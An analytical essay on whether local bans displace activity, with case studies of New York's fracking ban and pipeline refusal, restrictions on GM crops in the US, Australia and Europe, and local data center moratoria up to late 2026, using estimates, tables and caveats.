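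New York's moratorium affected two companies differently. Chesapeake Energy held leases in both New York and Pennsylvania and was among the biggest drillers in Bradford County, Pennsylvania. In 2013 it gave up a court fight to keep thousands of acres of leases in New York. It could use its rigs and crews in Pennsylvania or any of several other states. Norse Energy, which took over Anschutz Exploration's lawsuit against Dryden's local ban on appeal, had most of its acreage in New York, and the gas there could not be moved to another state for drilling. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2012.

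A company can rebuild a factory in another county, but the gas under New York stays there. Displacement in this case means that someone else produces different gas for the same buyers. The ban has so far delayed extraction by 18 years, and a future legislature could repeal it and let companies extract the gas.

### How much gas did others supply instead?

Most published estimates of fossil-fuel leakage are for oil. Prest, Fell and colleagues, for example, estimate that the emissions avoided are 40 to 50 percent of a barrel's total.

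Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute reached a similar figure in a 2014 study of the Keystone XL pipeline. Using a simple model of world supply and demand, they estimated that each extra barrel from Canada's oil sands would raise global oil consumption by 0.6 barrels. Consumption would rise because the extra oil would lower the price slightly, but by less than a full barrel because other producers would pump less. By the same reasoning, a barrel left in the ground has a leakage rate of about 0.4, the share that other producers would replace.

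Brian Prest's *Supply-Side Reforms to Oil and Gas Production on Federal Lands* (2022) is closer to New York's situation because it covers gas as well as oil, and restrictions on only some of the land. Companies shut out of federal land can lease private land or work abroad. In Prest's model, other producers replace much of the lost output, but emissions still fall.

None of these studies estimated the effect of New York's ban. Gas differs from oil because it mostly travels by pipeline, so a shortage in the Northeast does not immediately bring in supplies from across the world. A rough calculation can still show the likely size of the effect.

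Without the ban, New York might have produced a trillion cubic feet of gas a year, about a seventh of Pennsylvania's output in 2020 and 3 percent of the 34.5 trillion cubic feet that the whole country produced in 2021. The trillion is a guess and may be too high. The state's draft rules would have closed large areas to drilling, and when Cuomo's officials announced the ban, they said that low gas prices and local restrictions had made the likely economic benefit smaller than people once expected. By then, more than 30 upstate municipalities had bans and about 80 had moratoria, according to Crowell & Moring.

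The elasticities are assumptions too: 0.8 for supply elsewhere, and either 0.2 or 0.5 for demand.

| Demand elasticity | Leakage rate (L) | Gas that others supply (trillion cubic feet a year) | Fall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

On these assumptions, other producers replace roughly 60 to 80 percent of the gas New York would have produced, and the country produces about 0.6 to 1.1 percent less than it would without the ban. If New York would have produced only half as much as assumed, the drop is half as large.

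Little of the replacement gas needs to come from Pennsylvania, which produces about a fifth of the country's gas. If every producer responded in proportion to its size, New York's ban would have raised Pennsylvania's output by about 2 percent. The true figure could be higher, since New York gas would have competed with Pennsylvania gas for the same customers and some of the same pipelines. But even if all the replacement gas came from Pennsylvania, it would be at most 0.8 trillion cubic feet a year. The state's annual output has grown by nearly 7 trillion cubic feet since 2008, so almost all of that growth would have happened without the ban.

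The ban's effect on the climate is much less clear than its effect on gas production, because some buyers who used less gas used more coal. Burning gas releases 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million BTU and burning coal releases 211, according to figures in the Heritage study. If coal replaced more than about 55 percent of the energy from the missing gas, carbon dioxide from burning fuel would rise. That would not be surprising in the early 2010s, when American power plants switched readily between the two. Methane leaks from wells and pipelines add to the climate impact of gas, so producing less of it has a benefit that these figures leave out. Emissions would also be lower if conservation or wind power replaced some of the gas. A ban can therefore reduce gas production without reducing emissions, and people who supported New York's ban for different reasons may have to judge it differently.

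### The pipeline New York refused

New York probably affected Pennsylvania's gas industry more by refusing to let a company pipe gas into the state than by banning fracking. The Constitution pipeline would have run about 125 miles from Susquehanna County, Pennsylvania, to Schoharie County, New York, where it would have connected to lines serving New York and New England. It was designed to carry about 650 million cubic feet a day, or about 240 billion a year, which was between 4 and 5 percent of Pennsylvania's output in 2016.

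Federal regulators decide whether a company may build an interstate gas pipeline, and they approved the Constitution Pipeline in 2014. But the Clean Water Act lets each affected state block a pipeline over water quality. New York's environmental department refused the necessary permit in April 2016 because the developer, Williams, had not shown that the project would protect water quality, according to *Proposed 125-mile Constitution Pipeline to receive $42 million in taxpayer funding* (2026), a brief from Oil & Gas Watch, an environmental group's news service. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2017, and Williams canceled the project in February 2020.

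A company that loses a drilling site can look for another, but every direct route for gas from Susquehanna County to New England crosses New York. *New York Again Tries To Block Constitution Pipeline*, a commentary on JD Supra, objects that the state was in effect setting energy policy for all of New England, whether or not that region wanted the gas.

Prices suggest that the pipeline shortage was real. In the middle of the decade, gas in northeastern Pennsylvania often sold for a dollar or more below the national benchmark, because companies could produce more than the pipelines could carry. A new pipeline could therefore have increased production, and refusing it could have held production down. That would be the opposite of displacement, since New York's refusal would have lowered Pennsylvania's output instead of raising it. Comparing the two states would then understate the effect of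 New York's decision, because Pennsylvania would have lost output as well.

But producers gained another route in October 2018, when Williams finished Atlantic Sunrise, which can carry 1.7 billion cubic feet of gas a day south from northern Pennsylvania. That is more than two and a half times the Constitution pipeline's planned capacity. Cabot Oil and Gas, which would have been the Constitution's largest customer, became a major customer of Atlantic Sunrise. Williams had planned the project before New York refused the Constitution, so it was not a replacement, but it made the refusal matter less after 2018. Producers probably lost the most between 2016, when the Constitution might have opened, and 2018.

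Customers did not have the same alternative. On cold days, pipelines into New England run close to full, and power plants there turn to oil or imported liquefied gas. The Constitution pipeline would have only partly eased this, since other pipelines farther along the route were also congested.

It is also uncertain whether the permit refusal alone ended the project. In 2019 federal regulators decided that New York had given up its right to object by taking too long over the application. Williams abandoned the pipeline a few months later, even though its federal approvals were still active (Law360, *2nd Circ Kills All Approvals for 683M NY Pipeline*). The company said the expected return no longer justified the risk. Four years of delay probably contributed by raising costs and giving competing pipelines time to open. In 2022 a federal appeals court canceled the federal approvals, including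 the order that would have overridden New York's refusal.

Erickson and Lazarus faced the same uncertainty with Keystone XL. They estimated that the pipeline would increase emissions by anywhere from almost nothing to 110 million tons a year, depending on how much oil would have reached the market without it.

Williams revived the Constitution pipeline in 2025 with President Donald Trump's support. It withdrew its applications for state permits that November, after New York's regulators found three of them incomplete. The day Williams withdrew, the regulators approved another of its pipelines, through New Jersey to New York Harbor, that they had previously rejected, according to Reuters' *New York Greenlights Williams’ NESE Pipeline Permit as Constitution Project Withdraws*. In December, Williams asked federal regulators to reinstate the Constitution's old approval and waive the New York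 permit. New York formally opposed the request in January 2026 and warned that it could go to court, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Pushes Back on Constitution Gas Pipeline Proposal* (2026).

Federal regulators published an environmental assessment in August and set November 19, 2026, as the deadline for authorizing the pipeline, according to *As FERC’s Deadline for Public Comment on the Environmental Assessment* (2026), a statement from NYPIRG, which opposes the project. The Energy Department offered up to $42 million for permitting and other work before construction. But in late October the governor's office told Dalban that the state had no proposal for the pipeline before it, and regulators and environmental groups have questioned whether Williams can lawfully build without the state's approval.

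There may be little demand for the revived Constitution pipeline now. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that it had no customers, according to a headline in Marcellus Drilling News, a trade publication that favors drilling (*Bloomberg Throws Shade at Constitution Pipe, Claims No Customers*, 2026). If that is right, New York's continued opposition is stopping much less gas today than its refusal did in 2016.

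### Bans where there was nothing to drill

Vermont became the first state to ban fracking in May 2012, two and a half years before New York announced its own ban. Vermont had no gas wells and no known deposits worth drilling, so R in the leakage formula was zero and there was no drilling to move, delay or replace. Washington State, which also had no commercial gas production, banned fracking in 2019.

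Maryland is a less clear case because few companies still wanted to drill there when the state banned fracking in 2017. Its two westernmost counties sit on a small part of the Marcellus Shale. Companies leased land there during the early excitement over shale gas, but let most of those leases lapse as gas prices fell. The ban would prevent drilling if prices rose enough to bring companies back.

New York's fracking ban affected drillers more than Vermont's did, although the two count equally in a list of state bans. Drillers had leased land across southern New York and spent years trying to get permits there, whereas they lost nothing when Vermont banned fracking.

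## Genetically modified crops: bans on growing and bans on selling

A genetically modified (GM) crop carries genes that scientists have inserted or altered in a laboratory, usually to make the plant survive a weedkiller or kill the insects that feed on it. Farmers can plant GM seed wherever the climate suits it, so a local ban on growing a GM crop should move it elsewhere more easily than a fracking ban moves gas drilling. Most places that adopted such bans, however, had little GM planting to move, and buyers who refused GM crops have stopped more planting than government restrictions have.

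### County bans where little grew

In March 2004 Mendocino County, north of San Francisco, became the first county in the United States to ban GM crops. The measure won 56 percent of the vote, although the biotechnology industry had spent more than $500,000 trying to defeat it, according to the Associated Press's *Mendocino County votes to ban biotech crops* (2004). Word of Mouth's *Measure H* (2019) notes that most of the county's farmland was used for timber, pears and wine grapes. Opponents agreed that the ban would change nothing at first. Global Farmer Network's *Measure H and the War Against Biotech* said local farmers did not grow GM crops because nobody sold GM versions of what they grew.

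The industry spent more than $10 per registered voter to fight a ban in a county where it had almost nothing to sell. It probably feared that other counties would copy the ban.

After Mendocino County banned growing genetically modified crops in 2004, Trinity and Marin counties adopted bans later that year, while voters in Butte, San Luis Obispo and Humboldt rejected them, according to Sierra Club's *Northern California mixed on GMO bans*. Santa Cruz adopted a ban in 2006 and Humboldt did in 2014. Sonoma's voters approved one in 2016 after rejecting one in 2005, according to KQED's *GMO Crops Headed for Ban in Sonoma County*. None of the six counties with bans is in the Central Valley, where most of California's corn and cotton grows.

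GM varieties made up 40 percent of US corn acres in 2003, the year before Mendocino's vote, according to USDA Economic Research Service's *Adoption of genetically engineered corn in the United States, by trait, 2000–24*. By 2008 they covered more than half of the land in corn, cotton and soybeans. The share is now above 90 percent for soybeans, corn and upland cotton, the main American type, according to USDA Economic Research Service's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*. The county bans covered too little of the relevant farmland to have a visible effect on this growth, so the figures do not show what would have happened if Iowa had banned GM corn.

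Jackson County, Oregon, already had GM crops when its voters banned them in May 2014. The campaign began after organic farmers learned that the Swiss company Syngenta was growing GM sugar beet seed in nearby fields, according to PBS's *Oregonian county voters ban genetically engineered crops*. They feared that pollen from the beets would reach their own crops. The county's largest GM crop was alfalfa, which farmers grow for hay. Two farm families sued to stop the ban or win compensation, claiming $4.2 million for about 300 acres of GM alfalfa, according to Mintz (2015). By comparison, American farmers grow alfalfa on more than 15 million acres.

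The families settled in December 2015. They could keep their existing alfalfa for a time but agreed not to plant any more GM crops (Dubois 2015, *Deal reached in lawsuit over Oregon county's GMO law*). Syngenta said it would obey the ban but would not say whether it would leave the county (AgroPages, *Syngenta to comply with Jackson County GMO crops ban*).

Syngenta could legally have moved its beets from Jackson County to neighboring Josephine County. Josephine County had voted for a ban on the same day as Jackson County, but a 2013 state law overrode it, according to the Associated Press' *Oregon appeals court keeps blocking county's GMO ban* (2017). The law exempted Jackson County, whose measure had already qualified for the ballot, but kept the rest of the state open to the crops that Jackson County had banned.

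### Australia's moratoria

Australia offers a better test because its moratoria covered farmland where GM crops could grow, and the states lifted them in different years. In 2003 the national regulator, the OGTR, approved two types of GM canola, an oilseed, for planting anywhere in the country. States could still restrict the crop to protect their trade, and all the main canola-growing states did, because they feared that foreign buyers would refuse their grain. The OGTR's *Snapshot of Genetically Modified (GM) Canola in Australia* (2025) gives the date each state allowed planting. The shares come from *GM crops are crucial for WA's farming future*, by the industry group CropLife Australia.

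| State | GM canola allowed from | GM share of canola in 2010 (%) | GM share of canola in 2015 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 2008 | 8 | 11 |
| Victoria | 2008 | 16 | 13 |
| Western Australia | 2010 | 10 | 30 |
| South Australia | Late 2020, except Kangaroo Island | 0 | 0 |
| Tasmania | Banned until 2029 | 0 | 0 |

Australian farmers began planting GM canola within about a year each time a state repealed its moratorium, whereas no reactor orders followed for years after American states repealed their nuclear moratoria. The Australian moratoria had therefore been preventing some planting. But most farmers were slow to switch. In Canada, GM varieties took over nearly the whole canola crop in about a dozen years. In New South Wales and Victoria, they made up about an eighth of the crop or less after seven years. Their share of Australia's canola crop reached 46 percent in 2024.

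In *Independent Review of the South Australian GM Food Crop Moratorium*, a study for that state's government, Anderson (2019) attributes the slow start to the high license fee for GM seed, the lower price of GM grain, and the good alternatives available to Australian farmers. Breeders had produced canola that tolerated weedkillers without genetic modification, and had developed some of these varieties partly because of the moratoria. The restrictions thus encouraged a substitute that kept competing with GM canola after they ended. Western Australia was the last of the three to lift its ban but adopted the crop fastest, probably because its weeds were worse.

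Scott Biden, Stuart Smyth and David Hudson estimated in 2018 that the moratoria had cost canola farmers about A$486 million between 2004 and 2014. Biden (2016), in *Comparing the Adoption of Genetically Modified Canola in Canada and Australia*, the thesis behind the estimate, sets out the method:

- It starts with Canada's first ten years of GM canola and smooths them into an S-shaped curve, in which adoption is slow at first, then fast, then slow again.
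- It assumes that Australia would have followed this curve from 2004, leveling off at 80 percent of all canola.
- The gap between the curve and actual planting, about 4.6 million hectares over the eleven years, is the GM canola that farmers did not grow.
- Surveys of Australian growers in the first three years after the bans ended supply the gain from growing GM canola, about A$106 per hectare.

Biden calculated the last figure from yields, prices and the main costs. In the profit margins that growers reported directly, GM canola earned about A$42 per hectare less than other canola. By that measure, the moratoria saved farmers A$189 million. Biden prefers the calculated figure because a few extreme answers distorted the reported margins, and because farmers would not keep adopting a crop that lost them money. Those are fair reasons, but whether the moratoria appear to have hurt or helped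 farmers depends on which measure is used.

The estimated loss also depends heavily on the 80 percent ceiling. If the same curve leveled off at 46 percent, the share reached in 2024, the loss would be roughly A$230 million. With a ceiling of 20 percent, closer to the early uptake, it would be about A$35 million. Anderson assumed only 10 percent of South Australia's canola would have been GM, and put the cost to that state's farmers at between A$11 million and A$33 million from 2004 to 2018. Biden's figure for the same state is A$76 million over a shorter period.

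South Australia's share of the national canola area fell from a quarter in 2003 to an eleventh in 2017. Anderson does not attribute this decline to the state's moratorium, and the planting figures suggest that the moratorium had little to do with it. According to *GM canola growth in Australia*, the country's canola area grew by about 1.3 million hectares between 2009 and 2014, but GM canola accounted for only 0.3 million of that. Most of the new canola was non-GM, which South Australian farmers could also grow.

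The moratoria mainly postponed GM canola. Until 2008, growing it could hardly have moved to another part of Australia, because every state that grew much canola restricted GM varieties. Farmers grew non-GM canola in the meantime, so total output barely changed. Anderson estimates that South Australia would have produced only 4,000 to 7,000 more tonnes in 2018 without the moratorium, about 1 or 2 percent of a typical crop. Farmers cannot recover any extra yield they missed in those years, whereas the gas under New York can still be extracted.

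### Where the research went

Research can move to another state more easily than farming can. Anderson found that South Australia's moratorium discouraged research because scientists had no local market for new GM varieties. Even public funders preferred states that had lifted their bans. In 2014 Bayer opened a A$14 million plant breeding center in Victoria, and another seed company, Nuseed, spent A$7 million expanding its research nearby. Funding shrank at a plant genetics center in Adelaide, South Australia's capital. Some of this evidence comes from submissions to Anderson's review, many of them from people who wanted the moratorium to end. The companies might also have chosen Victoria without the moratorium.

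In January 2012, the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant science business from Limburgerhof, Germany, to North Carolina. It also planned to close research sites in Germany and Sweden and cut about 140 jobs in Europe, but keep laboratories in Berlin and in Ghent, Belgium.

BASF moved the headquarters and continued its work on crops for the Americas, but it stopped developing GM crops meant only for Europe. One of these was Amflora, a potato bred to supply starch for industry.

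No ban had forced BASF to leave. The European Union (EU) had approved its Amflora potato in 2010, and German farmers could legally plant it. BASF said further investment made no business sense because most consumers, farmers and politicians in many parts of Europe did not accept the technology. Moving the laboratories could not create a European market for the potato.

Hawaii's seed companies had more reason to stay. Breeders there can raise three or four generations of corn a year, so they can develop new varieties faster. When Maui voted on its moratorium in 2014, Monsanto and its allies spent nearly $8 million opposing it, about fifteen times what the industry had spent in Mendocino. After losing the vote, they sued, and they kept planting until federal courts struck down the county restrictions.

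The industry shrank anyway. The value of Hawaii's seed crops peaked around 2011, before the counties acted, and fell by about a third or more by the middle of the decade. In 2017, after the companies won in court, Syngenta sold its Hawaiian operations to Hartung Brothers, a Wisconsin company that continued to grow seed for it under contract. Lower crop prices and competition from winter nurseries elsewhere may explain much of the decline. The disputes probably discouraged investment in the islands, but the decline began too early for them to be its main cause.

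### When buyers pay less

Restrictions on selling a crop can change what farmers plant even where growing it is legal. Buyers can have a similar effect without any law by offering lower prices for the crop.

Between 2011 and 2018, non-GM canola in Western Australia sold for an average of A$32 more per tonne than GM canola. Anderson's calculations for South Australia use a difference of A$26 and a GM yield of 1.5 tonnes per hectare. On those figures, a farmer who switches to GM canola loses A$39 per hectare to the lower price but still gains A$38 per hectare overall. Without the price difference, the gain would be about twice as large.

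Countryman's *Non-GM canola plantings surge as price premium continues* reported that when drought in other states made non-GM canola scarcer, its premium rose as high as A$100 per tonne and Western Australia's GM planting stalled. With Anderson's figures, a premium of that size would turn the A$38 gain into a loss of about A$70 per hectare.

Farmers could respond to these prices because grain handlers kept GM and non-GM canola apart. The European Union, the biggest customer for Australian canola, tolerates up to 0.9 percent GM material in a non-GM load. Western Australia's main handler found that 0.04 percent of loads exceeded its limit. The EU bought about the same share of each main exporting state's canola exports, whether or not the state had a moratorium. South Australia's ban on growing GM crops therefore gave its farmers no obvious advantage with EU buyers, whom it was meant to reassure.

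### The wheat that Monsanto shelved

Monsanto had been working since 1994 on wheat that could survive its weedkiller Roundup. American farmers export about half their wheat, and major buyers in Japan and Europe said they would not accept the new variety. The Canadian Wheat Board, which then sold the prairie provinces' wheat abroad, said that more than four-fifths of its customers wanted guarantees that their wheat was not GM.

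Farmers who had no interest in the new wheat could also lose sales. Grain elevators mix wheat from many farms, so a buyer who tolerates no GM wheat may reject a whole shipment or stop buying from the region. Suppose a tenth of farmers adopt the new wheat and each saves 20 cents a bushel, but lost exports lower everyone's price by 50 cents. The adopters then lose 30 cents a bushel and the other farmers lose 50. If the export market were already lost, each farmer might still gain by switching to the new wheat, so growers' groups had reason to stop it before anyone planted it commercially.

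In May 2004 Monsanto shelved its genetically modified wheat, before the US Department of Agriculture had decided whether to allow it. Fear of losing exports was a major reason, but the company also said the market had become less attractive because farmers in the United States and Canada were planting nearly 25 percent less spring wheat than in 1997. Farmers kept growing ordinary wheat or planted other crops, so the result was mostly substitution.

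Moving the wheat to another exporting country would have met the same objection. In 2009, wheat groups from the United States, Canada and Australia said they would work toward introducing GM wheat at the same time, so that no country would be the only one to risk losing customers.

Later events showed that buyers' warnings were serious. In 2006 the EU halted trade in American rice after finding traces of an unapproved GM variety. In 2013 Japan suspended imports of American wheat because some of Monsanto's GM wheat, shelved nine years earlier, had turned up in Oregon, according to *From convention to innovation*, a review of Australian wheat breeding.

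### The potato that food companies refused

No state banned Monsanto's NewLeaf potato, which was engineered to resist the Colorado potato beetle. American farmers began growing it commercially in the mid-1990s, and plantings peaked at about 50,000 acres, a few percent of the country's potatoes.

A handful of companies bought a large share of the potato crop to make french fries and chips. In 1999 and 2000, as public concern about GM food grew, the processor McCain said it would stop accepting Monsanto's GM potato, NewLeaf, and McDonald's told its suppliers not to use it. Other large buyers did the same. A farmer with a contract to supply potatoes for fries could not avoid these restrictions by planting in another county. Monsanto withdrew NewLeaf in 2001.

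NewLeaf might have struggled even without these refusals. Imidacloprid, a new insecticide that also killed the beetle, came onto the market at about the same time. Farmers could give up NewLeaf more easily because they had an effective alternative that their customers accepted, which makes it harder to tell how much the food companies' refusals reduced its planting.

### Modified wheat returns

GM wheat eventually came to market through Argentina. The Argentine company Bioceres developed a drought-tolerant variety called HB4, using a gene from sunflowers. Argentina approved it in 2020 on the condition that Brazil, its largest wheat customer, agree to import it, which Brazil did in 2021.

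At first a few farmers grew HB4 under agreements with Bioceres. The company then began selling the seed more widely in Argentina, the first commercial sales of GM wheat seed anywhere, according to AgWeb's *Argentine Company First to Sell GM Wheat Seeds*. Brazil and Paraguay have also approved planting it.

In August 2024 the US Department of Agriculture cleared HB4 wheat for cultivation, according to Bioceres Crop Solutions. UkrAgroConsult's *GMO Wheat Developer Plunges Most in Two Years Amid Setbacks* reported soon afterward that Bioceres expected to need up to three years to adapt the wheat and breed enough seed, so sales might not begin until 2027. The company was also planning slower growth outside the controlled system that keeps HB4 separate from other wheat. In September 2025 it named the Colorado Wheat Research Foundation as its American partner, according to DTN's *GM Wheat Collaboration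 Announced* (2025).

Foreign buyers still influence that schedule. In March 2025 Bioceres committed to the American wheat industry's principles for GM varieties, which call for food and feed approvals in major export markets, agreed limits on accidental mixing and a test that can detect the modified wheat. Permission to plant in the United States is therefore only one of several steps toward selling the seed there.

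### Europe's opt-out

In March 2015 the EU let member states ban the growing of GM crops it had already approved. They could ban a crop in all or part of their territory for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without showing that it was dangerous. By October, seventeen countries had opted out, as had Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and Wallonia in Belgium.

In 2015, European farmers grew only one GM crop, an insect-resistant corn called MON 810. They planted about 117,000 hectares of it, more than 90% in Spain and the rest in Portugal, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Romania. None of those five countries opted out, and the total rose to about 136,000 hectares in 2016. Spain's area later fell for reasons other than an opt-out. Farmers worldwide planted a record 216 million hectares of GM crops in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025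 Global GM Crop Data*.

Earlier national bans had stopped more planting. French farmers grew about 22,000 hectares of MON 810 in 2007, the year before France banned it. Germany had about 3,000 hectares when it banned the crop in 2009. Spain's area stayed between roughly 75,000 and 80,000 hectares through 2010, so there is no sign that the French crop moved there. French farmers could plant ordinary corn instead.

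The opt-out could have stopped crops that were awaiting approval, but few companies were still trying to bring them to Europe. BASF had stopped developing genetically modified crops for Europe in 2012, and in 2013 Monsanto said it would withdraw its pending applications to grow new crops there.

None of these bans kept GM crops out of Europe's food supply, because European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soybeans. *Removing politics from innovations that improve food security* argues that governments with growing bans end up supporting farmers abroad. But Europe already bought most of its soybeans from the Americas before GM varieties existed, so counting all these imports as displacement would greatly exaggerate the effect of the bans.

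The EU has adopted looser rules for plants made with some newer techniques. The rules cover plants whose own DNA breeders have changed at chosen points, and plants with added genes from species they could cross with naturally. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, but will apply only from July 17, 2028. Until then, these plants remain under the older GM rules.

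From 2028, EU authorities will treat some plants made with new genomic techniques like conventional ones after verifying that they qualify. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment, authorization and a GM label, as the European Commission's *New genomic techniques* explains. Because the 2015 opt-out is part of GM law, countries should still be able to use it against plants with more complex changes, but not against those treated as conventional.

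The regulation also covers imported plants, and it bars organic farmers from using plants made with these techniques, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026). An American or Argentine breeder whose disease-resistant potato qualifies as conventional will be able to sell it across the EU without GM authorization. McDonald's and other large buyers can still refuse it.

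## Data centers: what local restrictions had stopped by late 2026

Local governments adopted 603 restrictions on data centers between January 2017 and October 2026, by Miklian's count, and 534 of them date from 2026. Large data centers take years to develop, so these restrictions have had little time to affect what developers finish. By late 2026 they had delayed a few large projects, but there was no good evidence that they had reduced construction nationally.

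### Why published counts run from 54 to 603

In July 2026 the Bipartisan Policy Center, a research group in Washington, identified 54 local moratoria on data centers (S&P Global, 2026). In August, Heatmap counted more than 530 local bans and restrictions. In October, ABC 10 News San Diego reported that nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused data centers (*Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026), while Tom's Hardware referred to more than 300 moratoria (*300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). Miklian's total for October was 603.

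Restrictions were spreading quickly, but that explains little of the difference between the counts. Heatmap's much larger total came only weeks after the count of 54. Three months before that count, another tracker had already found 69 places with an active moratorium, according to Deseret News (2026).

The totals also measure different things. The tracker that Deseret News cites includes only moratoria still in force, most of them lasting six to 12 months. ABC 10's figure is the number of communities, so a town that adopts a pause and then a ban should appear only once. Miklian counts each restriction separately and includes those that have ended. By October, 19 of the 603 had expired, and local governments had replaced 30 and rescinded six.

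Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how thoroughly people searched. A township may record its moratorium only in the minutes of a board meeting, where a search of news stories will miss it. Miklian's total comes from a dataset that Bommarito (2026) describes in *Moratorium Nation*. Bommarito built it by using AI agents to collect about 4,400 ordinances, minutes, news articles and other documents from all 50 states. According to its *Methodology*, the dataset also covers moratoria on batteries, solar, wind and cryptocurrency mining, so its full total overstates the number of data center restrictions.

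A wide search also brings in more mistakes. The dataset's compilers flagged 234 of Miklian's 603 records for checking against the original source. The documentation for the April version is also inconsistent. *Known gaps and limitations* dates about 130 moratoria to 2025 and 2026 together, but Bommarito's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) puts more than 130 in the first four months of 2026 alone. The true number of data center restrictions is probably in the hundreds, but 603 is not an exact count.

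### Most restricted counties had no project

The 603 restrictions fall in 445 counties, about one in seven nationwide. Many of them cover only a city or township rather than the whole county.

Miklian matched these counties to an inventory of 2,191 data center projects, drawn from four public sources.

| Projects on record when the county's first restriction passed | Counties | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
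| No project at any time | 256 | 57.5 |
| At least one project | 147 | 33.0 |
| Timing unclear | 33 | 7.4 |
| Projects only afterward | 9 | 2.0 |

The inventory may have missed projects in some of the 256 counties where it listed none. Others acted because of what was happening nearby. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June 2026 after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached nearby communities. Independence County, Arkansas, had no specific proposal when it declared a moratorium through 2031 because of its limited water supply. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks opposition to data centers, reports all three examples in its *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

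Superior's moratorium could prevent displacement, since it closes one obvious alternative if Hermantown refuses Google. Independence County's may never affect anyone.

However, projects do prompt restrictions. Governments had adopted restrictions in 27 percent of the counties with a recorded project, compared with 10 percent of those without one. Counties were most likely to adopt a first restriction in the six months beginning with a project's announcement. In that period, the monthly chance of adoption was about 1.8 percentage points higher than before an announcement or in counties without a project. The average monthly chance across all counties and months in the comparison was about 0.1 percent.

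### Did restricted projects get built less often?

Miklian then compared 898 projects whose county and announcement month were known. A project counted as facing an early restriction if a government in its county adopted one in the month of the announcement or the next five months.

| Status by October 2026 | Early restriction in the county | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Construction started | 18 (16%) | 370 (47%) |
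| Canceled | 24 (22%) | 71 (9%) |
| Announced but not started | 68 (62%) | 347 (44%) |
| Total | 110 | 788 |

Much of the 31-percentage-point gap in construction starts comes from timing. Developers announced 86 of the 110 restricted projects in 2026, so those had at most ten months to start construction, while many of the others had years.

When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for size, the gap shrank to 7.9 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from a start rate 16.8 points lower to one 2.0 points higher. For 110 projects, the estimate amounts to about nine fewer starts, with a range from 18 fewer to two more. The restrictions may have stopped or delayed a meaningful number of projects, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

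The higher cancellation rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only eight of the 24 canceled projects were clearly canceled after the restriction. Ten were canceled before it and six in the same month. Some of the eight could also be misdated, since nine of the 24 dates are for the report that documented the cancellation, not the cancellation itself. A later moratorium cannot have caused the ten earlier cancellations, though the prospect of one might have discouraged the developers.

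Because Miklian's comparison matches projects to rules by county, it also wrongly applies a city's rule to projects elsewhere in the county. The study pairs the 110 projects with the local rules that might apply to them, and only 39 of the 175 pairings involve a rule adopted by a county government.

The comparison also includes exempt projects, such as the Nebius project in Independence, Missouri. Excluding that project raises the estimated gap slightly, to 8.8 points, and the interval still includes zero. Birmingham also let a DC Blox expansion and another Nebius project continue.

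Including projects that no restriction covered makes restrictions look less effective than they are, while including projects that had already failed makes them look more effective. Before a council votes, grid connections or financing may already have determined whether a project goes ahead.

Miklian found that restrictions stopped a smaller share of projects where residents had organized beforehand, but had expected a larger share. Construction had started on 17 of the 71 projects in counties where opposition was recorded before the restriction, and on one of the 39 in other counties. After the same adjustments, the difference was 18.8 percentage points, with an interval that excludes zero.

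Miklian suggests that a permit application gives residents something definite to oppose, but that once it is filed, a moratorium on new applications can no longer stop the project. If so, organized opposition tends to appear where projects are already well advanced. But the result depends on whether the sources recorded every protest. In a check of 100 records from one tracker of opposition groups, the source excerpts fully supported the named group in only seven cases and partly supported it in ten.

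### Weak evidence of spread

To test whether restrictions spread from county to county, Miklian looked at counties that shared an opposition group with a neighbor that had adopted its first restriction in the previous three months. Their monthly chance of adopting one too was 5.8 percentage points higher, but this estimate is based on five adoptions, and its interval runs from 1.2 points lower to 12.7 points higher.

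The estimate for counties that shared a group but not a border was 1.4 points, based on fourteen adoptions, and its interval also includes zero. The paper's abstract describes a "strong proximity spillover effect," which is more than these estimates support. Groups may also choose to work in counties that were already likely to act.

A case from Iowa shows how hard it is to tell whether one local government is imitating another. Linn County paused new data center applications in the summer of 2026, and Iowa Public Radio reported on the decision. Seven weeks later, Waterloo, in Black Hawk County, adopted its own pause. Waterloo's residents may have heard about Linn County on the radio, but they had also learned that their city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar, which would have been reason enough to object.

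### How much capacity is late

SemiAnalysis started with the capacity it expected developers to build and checked which local restrictions applied. In September 2026 it found roughly 20 GW of planned capacity in places with restrictions but expected only 1.5 GW of it to be late. Most of the rest either already had legal protection or would not need the affected approval until the pause had ended (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*).

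By mid-October the firm had raised its estimate to 2.3 GW, spread over three projects, according to Tom's Hardware. That was 11 percent of the 21 GW of capacity in restricted places, up from 7.5 percent a month earlier, and equivalent to about 6 percent of the 38 GW the firm expected to open in 2027. If all three projects open a year late, the country will go without 2.3 GW of computing capacity for that year but will still get the data centers.

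The October figure leaves out Texas's pause on state environmental permits, which could affect much more capacity than the local rules. It may also leave out projects that developers had already abandoned, since construction forecasts don't include canceled campuses.

The audits are most convincing for capacity due by the end of 2027, because a new zoning moratorium usually comes too late to stop buildings already under construction. In the 20 states where SemiAnalysis expects the most construction, developers had already started building about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due that year. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) identifies 40 campuses with more than 24 GW in advanced construction, most of them more than halfway finished.

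The outlook for 2028 is less certain. Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add 62.2 GW that year, but developers had not started building most of it by November 2026. Many of those projects still need permits, so restrictions that hardly affect the 2027 total could have a larger effect on the 2028 total.

### Why other totals look so much larger

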